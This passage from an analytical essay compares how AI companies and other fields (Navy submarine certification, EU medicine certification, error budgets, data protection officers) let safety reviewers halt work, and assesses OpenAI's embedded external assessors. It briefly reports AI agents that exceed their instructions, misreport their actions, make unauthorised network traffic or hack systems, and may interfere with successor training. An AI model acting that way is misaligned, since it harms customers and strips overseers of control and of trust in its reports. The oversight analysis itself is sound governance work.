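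According to the system card, Anthropic also held a 24-hour alignment review before it let employees use an early version widely, a step it had not taken for earlier models. The review was shorter than the week OpenAI's staff had for GPT-4o, but a company can withdraw a model from its own employees more easily than from the public.

In June Anthropic released what Axios called a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research and labs, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it. At OpenAI, the head of safety explained why the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's product staff may have agreed with the restrictions on Mythos, or they may simply have been announcing a product. Neither company's public statements show whether a reviewer had asked for more restrictions.

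A company gives up much less by restricting a release than by cancelling it. Anthropic could still earn money from Mythos, help defenders and learn how the model behaved in use. Reviewers are therefore more likely to win a restriction, and it may be enough for a model that is dangerous mainly when malicious people use it. Restricting access would have been a poor remedy for GPT-6.1 Astra, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did can harm honest customers too.

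Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to pause training. In February it had weakened its commitment to stop if it could not control a model's capabilities. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its own pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards the report described. By 2 September it had paused some training after break-ins by AI agents, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The pause may be consistent with the report, whose conclusion depended on the safeguards working. But a safety reviewer at Anthropic who called for a pause in mid-August would have been arguing against the company's published position, even though the company paused some training within three weeks.

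## Arrangements that let a reviewer stop the work

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a safety reviewer who wants to stop a release usually has to persuade an executive. In some other fields, the work cannot go ahead until a reviewer agrees. The US Navy's Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE) has worked this way since 1963.

### Three parties who must agree on a submarine

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy believes that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. During Thresher's last maintenance, inspectors could check its silver-brazed joints only if this did not delay the vessel. They checked 145 of roughly 3,000 joints and found 14% substandard. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that more than 400 joints may have been substandard if the rest were similar.

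SUBSAFE has a narrow purpose, which is to keep water out of a submarine and let it recover from a flood. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Three separate parts of the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) share the work:

- The programme manager runs the project and is responsible for its cost and schedule.
- The technical authority, a body of engineers, sets the safety requirements and decides whether to allow any exception.
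- The safety and quality office audits the work against the requirements.

Before a submarine's sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official, with the other two present and in agreement. Sullivan testified that each participant "has the authority to stop the certification process" until someone resolves the problem. A second review follows the trials.

The Navy's SUBSAFE program requires "objective quality evidence", such as weld records and test results, and the Navy will not certify a submarine without it, even if the work was good. This evidence is the "hard information" that the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model can demand before approving a project. The burden of proof is on the shipyard, so a safety officer does not have to show that a joint is bad.

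NASA (2002) studied SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, in the months before the loss of the shuttle Columbia. It found that programme managers could not waive a safety requirement without asking the technical authority. The authority let shipyards approve minor departures within set limits. The safety office and the managers who built new submarines reported to the head of the Navy through separate lines. The separation was weaker for submarines already in service, because their managers belonged to the same directorate as the safety office. NASA gave "no certification, no submarine" as its reason for judging the programme fairly immune to budget pressure.

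Sullivan described no procedure for overruling a refusal. A senior admiral could presumably replace whoever refused, but that would be slower and more conspicuous than rejecting advice in a meeting, which is what Griffin did at NASA.

### What SUBSAFE's record can prove

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. From then until Sullivan's testimony in 2003 it lost one, USS Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. NAVSEA states that no SUBSAFE-certified submarine has ever been lost.

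At the old rate the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, so luck is a poor explanation for the change. But submarines, training and navigation also improved, and the figures cannot separate their effects from SUBSAFE's. They are even weaker evidence about the independent safety office, because the Navy created it only in September 1985 and no certified submarine had sunk in the 22 years before that.

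The events around 1985 are better evidence for having such an office. Its audits found discrepancies, and safety-critical parts had broken down several times. A group of senior reviewers then found complacency "fostered by past success" and staff who had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements, a decline that had gone unnoticed because there had been no losses.

The Navy has also used its power to refuse certification. In January 2020 it revoked the certification of the Vermont, a new submarine that had not yet entered service, according to *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher* (2020). This case shows that a certificate can be withdrawn from a very expensive, nearly finished product, but not how often this happens.

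The Navy's reactor programme reached a similar result without a separate safety office. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) found that Naval Reactors had made safety part of everyone's job, much as supporters of the enabler role recommend. But all the relevant technical managers, as well as the programme manager, had to agree to critical decisions. An organisation can therefore embed its reviewers and still require their consent.

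### The person who certifies each batch of medicine

European Union law gives a similar power to one employee. A company that makes medicines must have at least one Qualified Person, a specialist with a relevant degree and practical experience. The company may not sell a batch until the Qualified Person certifies in a register that it meets the legal requirements, so they can block a sale by not certifying the batch.

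The Qualified Person bears this duty personally. EU countries must enforce it through official measures or a professional code of conduct, and they may suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting it. If a sales director presses for a batch to ship quickly, the Qualified Person has a good reason to refuse, because signing could end their career.

No executive can lawfully override the refusal and sell the batch. A company with several Qualified Persons might ask a more lenient one, as Alphacorp's managers did with their lawyers. The EU's medicines directive also gives Qualified Persons no special protection from dismissal. But if a company replaces one unexpectedly, it must immediately tell the regulator, which can then ask what the previous person refused to sign.

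A Qualified Person's certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it. In 2018 European regulators recalled versions of valsartan, a blood-pressure medicine, because an ingredient from a Chinese factory contained a probable carcinogen. The contamination probably dated from a 2012 change in the manufacturing process. Qualified Persons had the power to refuse the batches and a personal reason to use it, but they certified them for years because the standard tests did not cover that substance.

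Companies seldom publish their Qualified Persons' refusals, so it is hard to say how many dangerous batches the system has stopped. Some of the benefit also comes earlier, when a factory corrects a fault because it knows a Qualified Person will have to sign.

### A failure limit that freezes releases

Software developers want to release new features, and the engineers who keep a service running know that every change might break it. Google tries to settle this conflict in advance with error budgets, which are agreed limits on how much failure is acceptable, so that the decision does not rely on anyone's courage at the last minute.

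A service meant to work 99.9% of the time may fail for about 40 minutes in four weeks. This allowance is its error budget. If a faulty release takes the service down for 25 minutes, the team has about 15 minutes left. Google's engineers published an example policy in *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018). Under that policy, a team that has exceeded its budget for the previous four weeks must halt all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation or the response.

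An error budget suits the enabler role well. While budget remains, the team can release changes without arguing over each one, which avoids the delays that the DORA surveys associate with approval boards. Developers also have a reason to test carefully, because a bad release may delay the next one. When the budget runs out and releases freeze, the reliability engineers are applying a rule that the product managers already accepted.

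An error budget stops the next release only after users have suffered from earlier ones. That is acceptable for a slow website but not for a danger that could kill people the first time. An error budget also works only when failures are frequent and easy to count, and whoever sets the reliability target can lower it. A published policy does not show how often managers grant exceptions, so it is weak evidence that they enforce a release freeze when a launch is valuable.

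An AI company could use an error budget for ordinary faults, such as an agent deleting files without permission, and freeze new versions once such incidents exceed an agreed rate. But it could not sensibly wait for a failure before stopping a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

### Protected advisers who cannot refuse

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. The organisation must involve the officer early in anything that affects personal data. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it, and the officer reports directly to top management. Few of the reviewers in the bank and technology studies had protection this strong.

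The officer's task, though, is to advise and monitor. Management can launch a product that the officer considers unlawful, but European regulators recommend that it write down its reasons for rejecting the officer's advice. The officer can contact the regulator, which can ban the use of the data.

The GDPR can delay a launch. If an organisation finds that a project would carry a high risk that it has not reduced, it must consult the regulator before starting. The regulator has up to eight weeks to respond and can extend this by six more. But the organisation itself judges whether the remaining risk is high, and although it must ask its data protection officer for advice on that judgement, it may reject the advice.

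A data protection officer's independence also depends on having no conflicting job. In 2020 Belgium's regulator fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. The officer would have been checking decisions made by their own departments.

Bamberger and Mulligan found influential privacy officers in Germany, where the protected role has a long history, so the protection may well make advice more candid and harder to ignore. It helps with two of the three conditions for an effective veto, detection and willingness to object, but does little to keep the objection from being overruled.

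### Why workers seldom stop the work

Many oil, chemical and construction companies have policies that give any worker stop-work authority, which is the right to stop a job that looks unsafe. NASA made the same promise before the Columbia accident. People often do not use this authority.

Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had stop-work authority when it exploded in April 2010, killing 11 of them. Even with this authority, only about half of the workers interviewed by the safety firm Lloyd's Register a few weeks earlier felt that they could report a risky situation without reprisal, the New York Times later reported.

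Social discomfort can be enough to keep people quiet. Ragain and colleagues (2011) surveyed more than 2,600 employees, who said they stepped in on only about two in five of the unsafe acts they saw. The most common reason for holding back was expecting the other person to become defensive or angry. The consultancy behind the survey sells training in how to speak up, so it had some interest in finding a problem. Weber and colleagues (2018) later studied what helps and hinders workers in stopping unsafe work. Their title, "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done", quotes a common worry.

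Stopping a job has immediate, visible drawbacks for the worker who does it, and the worker gets little credit for preventing an accident because the accident never happens. The danger may also be uncertain. Giving everyone the right to stop work can make each person less likely to do so, because they may expect someone better informed to act.

Toyota made it easier for workers to report problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the cord that any worker on its assembly line can pull, with a rule that nobody may punish them for it. In practice, the cord first calls a team leader. The line stops if the two of them can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that section, or if nobody comes to help by then. A worker can therefore ask for help without first deciding whether the problem justifies a stop.

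### Which features suit an enabler

The arrangements differ most in who can let the work go ahead despite an objection.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse | Who can let the work go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | The programme manager, the technical authority or the safety office | Nobody alone, though the technical authority can approve exceptions |
| Qualified Person | The Qualified Person | Another Qualified Person who will certify the batch |
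| Error budget | Nobody has to, because the limit triggers the freeze | The chief technology officer, in Google's example |
| Data protection officer | Nobody, since the officer only advises | The organisation's management |
| Stop-work authority | Any worker | Usually a supervisor |

Several features recur across these arrangements, and most are compatible with helping the business. One is early access to the work, the main benefit that enablers promise. SUBSAFE applies its requirements from the design stage, and the GDPR requires that the reviewer be involved early.

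Thresholds fixed in advance may work best for a reviewer who is also expected to help teams launch. The reviewer can spend months helping a team meet a written standard, and if the team fails, blocking the launch is less of a personal betrayal. Citing a rule also takes less courage than defending an opinion. The reviewer still needs some power to stop work over a danger that the thresholds don't cover.

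Recording overrides need not harm a good working relationship if the record is limited to a few serious disputes. Protecting reviewers from dismissal need not harm it either, because a reviewer who is hard to dismiss can still be helpful. However, this protection does not give a reviewer a veto, and data protection officers are protected but have none. Qualified Persons can veto without any special protection from dismissal.

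A reviewer who reports to someone outside the project can work closely with the project team but cannot be placed under the product manager. According to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, Ray Johnson of the Aerospace Corporation told Congress that the corporation shared broad goals with the Air Force office it worked with but stayed completely separate from the programmes it checked.

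Personal legal duty is the hardest arrangement to combine with the enabler role. A reviewer who can be punished for a wrong approval, but not for a wrong refusal, has a reason to be too strict, and product teams may then tell the reviewer less. But the duty gives a friendly reviewer a reason to refuse that colleagues can understand. The Qualified Person, who has this duty, is usually an employee who works with the factory every day.

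None of these features is enough unless the enabler also has a say in whether a product may launch, as Bank E's chief credit officer did.

### Proposals for AI companies

Schuett's 2023 paper on internal audit makes the most modest of the main proposals. An audit team at an AI company would report to the board on whether the company's risk management works. It could discover that a safety team lacks staff or that managers ignore the safety team's advice, and employees could bring concerns to it. It would not approve launches. Schuett accepts that the audit team would add friction and might come to serve senior managers' interests. An audit could help a board protect the people who have a veto, but it could not replace the veto.

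Some dangers arise before any public launch. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model in use inside a company might start running without authorisation or interfere with the training of its successor. The group's earlier paper, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), proposed a board to oversee internal deployment. Such a board would fill a gap, because many release rules apply only when the public gets access. It could stop a deployment if employees needed its approval before using a model, which would make it resemble a Qualified Person. If they only had to inform it, the board would be closer to a data protection officer.

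Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose an institutional veto over military and other abusive uses of AI research. The veto would cover the transfer and use of the research but not the research itself or its publication. A committee could block a transfer or use only when a predefined trigger applied, such as a likely breach of international law. The proposal also includes appeals, rules against retaliation, and a share in the decision for people from the communities most exposed to these uses.

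They support the proposal with a simple model of how responsibility fades as more people share it. With n people in the chain, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is:

αⁿ⁻¹ ÷ n

α is the chance that each additional person coordinates with the rest. With six people and α at 0.95, the share is about 13%. With a veto, the share is 100% by assumption, so the model is not evidence that a veto works. It leaves out the two failures that matter most here, a committee that is afraid to refuse and one that an executive ignores. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors might capture a veto and call for studies of real veto decisions.

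The triggers, appeals and protection from retaliation would transfer well to product launches. Choosing committee members would be harder. They would be independent because they have no stake in the company's success, but for the same reason the company is unlikely to agree to give them power over its products.

### A named decision owner and a supervisor who can halt

*Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues, contains the most developed design for stopping work at an AI company. Every important decision would have a named owner. This includes the release itself and earlier choices, such as which incidents to classify as minor, because those choices may make the release nearly inevitable. Someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the result would challenge each decision before it is made. The public would see a summary, but the challenger's name would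 stay confidential so that a junior employee could object safely.

The second measure is a supervisor inside the company whom the company does not control. All participating AI companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would run it. The supervisor would raise a concern first with a named executive, then with the company's board and finally with the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person holding the power to stop would not report to the chief executive, who could not dismiss them. They could halt three kinds of action:

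- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a restricted test environment

Under the third measure, each company would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team needed to check it. It would also state in advance which checks must be complete before the next step. A widening gap between the two times would be a sign that reviewers were falling behind, though it would not show whether a model was safe. In July's Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's engineers had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance for about two months.

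For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish who holds each power and who can override it. This first stage would not halt any work. A later contract would add the power to do so, and would take effect only once enough companies had signed, so that no company had to bind itself alone. They concede that a company facing a very costly stop might withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere, and that lasting oversight would need a law.

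The design has most of the features that recur in the older arrangements, but the evidence for it is indirect. The paper lists 50 precedents, from juries to product recalls, but the authors chose them as illustrations and did not compare them with similar cases where nobody could refuse. One precedent is the poll before a rocket launch, in which a single "no-go" holds the countdown. Yet Discovery launched in 2006 despite two "no-go" votes at its readiness review. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

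### Whether OpenAI's embedded assessors can stop anything

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four groups.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own safeguards. METR will study bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the company's tests for deception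 and similar faults.

The published terms cover what the assessors may see and report, and they let the assessors warn OpenAI but not stop its work. Transluce lists no right to delay or halt a release, and OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. METR can set the priorities of its assessment, but it cannot set conditions that OpenAI must meet before proceeding.

Outside reviewers might help someone else stop a release. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. It can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. Outside information could make the committee's power much more useful, but a six-week review may finish after the launch it could have influenced, and the committee is not obliged to act. Apollo Research had warned in September, in *Principles for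 Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that such assessments might achieve little if companies gave the findings little consideration in their decisions.

The assessors are only partly independent. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove confidential material from its report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right, and its terms forbid redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable.

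Critics were disappointed by the access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who noted that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious worry might well keep quiet. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

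Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of groups and welcomes OpenAI's voluntary step, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. The programme should improve detection, especially because the assessors can examine training as well as finished models.

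### Delay, wrong refusals and capture

A reviewer with real power to stop launches will sometimes stop a safe product. How much this matters depends largely on how long the stop lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a launch costs $10 million a day and that the danger, if real, would cause $5 billion of harm. If the reviewer can find out in five days whether the danger is real, the stop costs $50 million and is worth it when the chance of real danger is above 1%. If finding out takes 90 days, the stop costs $900 million and the chance must be above 18%. A reviewer can therefore reasonably act on much weaker evidence when checks are quick.

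This supports one of the rules that Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest, a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. They would also allow fast appeals. Appeals reduce the harm from wrong refusals, but the company must again decide who can override the reviewer. If the chief executive hears the appeal, the reviewer's role becomes advisory again.

Personal accountability can also distort judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare an overcautious decision maker to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging a decision by the evidence available at the time rather than by its outcome. That is fair, but a reviewer may still doubt that the public would apply the same standard after a disaster.

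Capture is harder to notice than delay because everything seems to run smoothly. Outside supervisors need the company's cooperation to understand its models, and many people qualified for the work have worked for AI companies or hope to. Common funding, fixed terms and a waiting period before a supervisor may join the company would reduce this dependence. Even an independent supervisor may hesitate to act. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.
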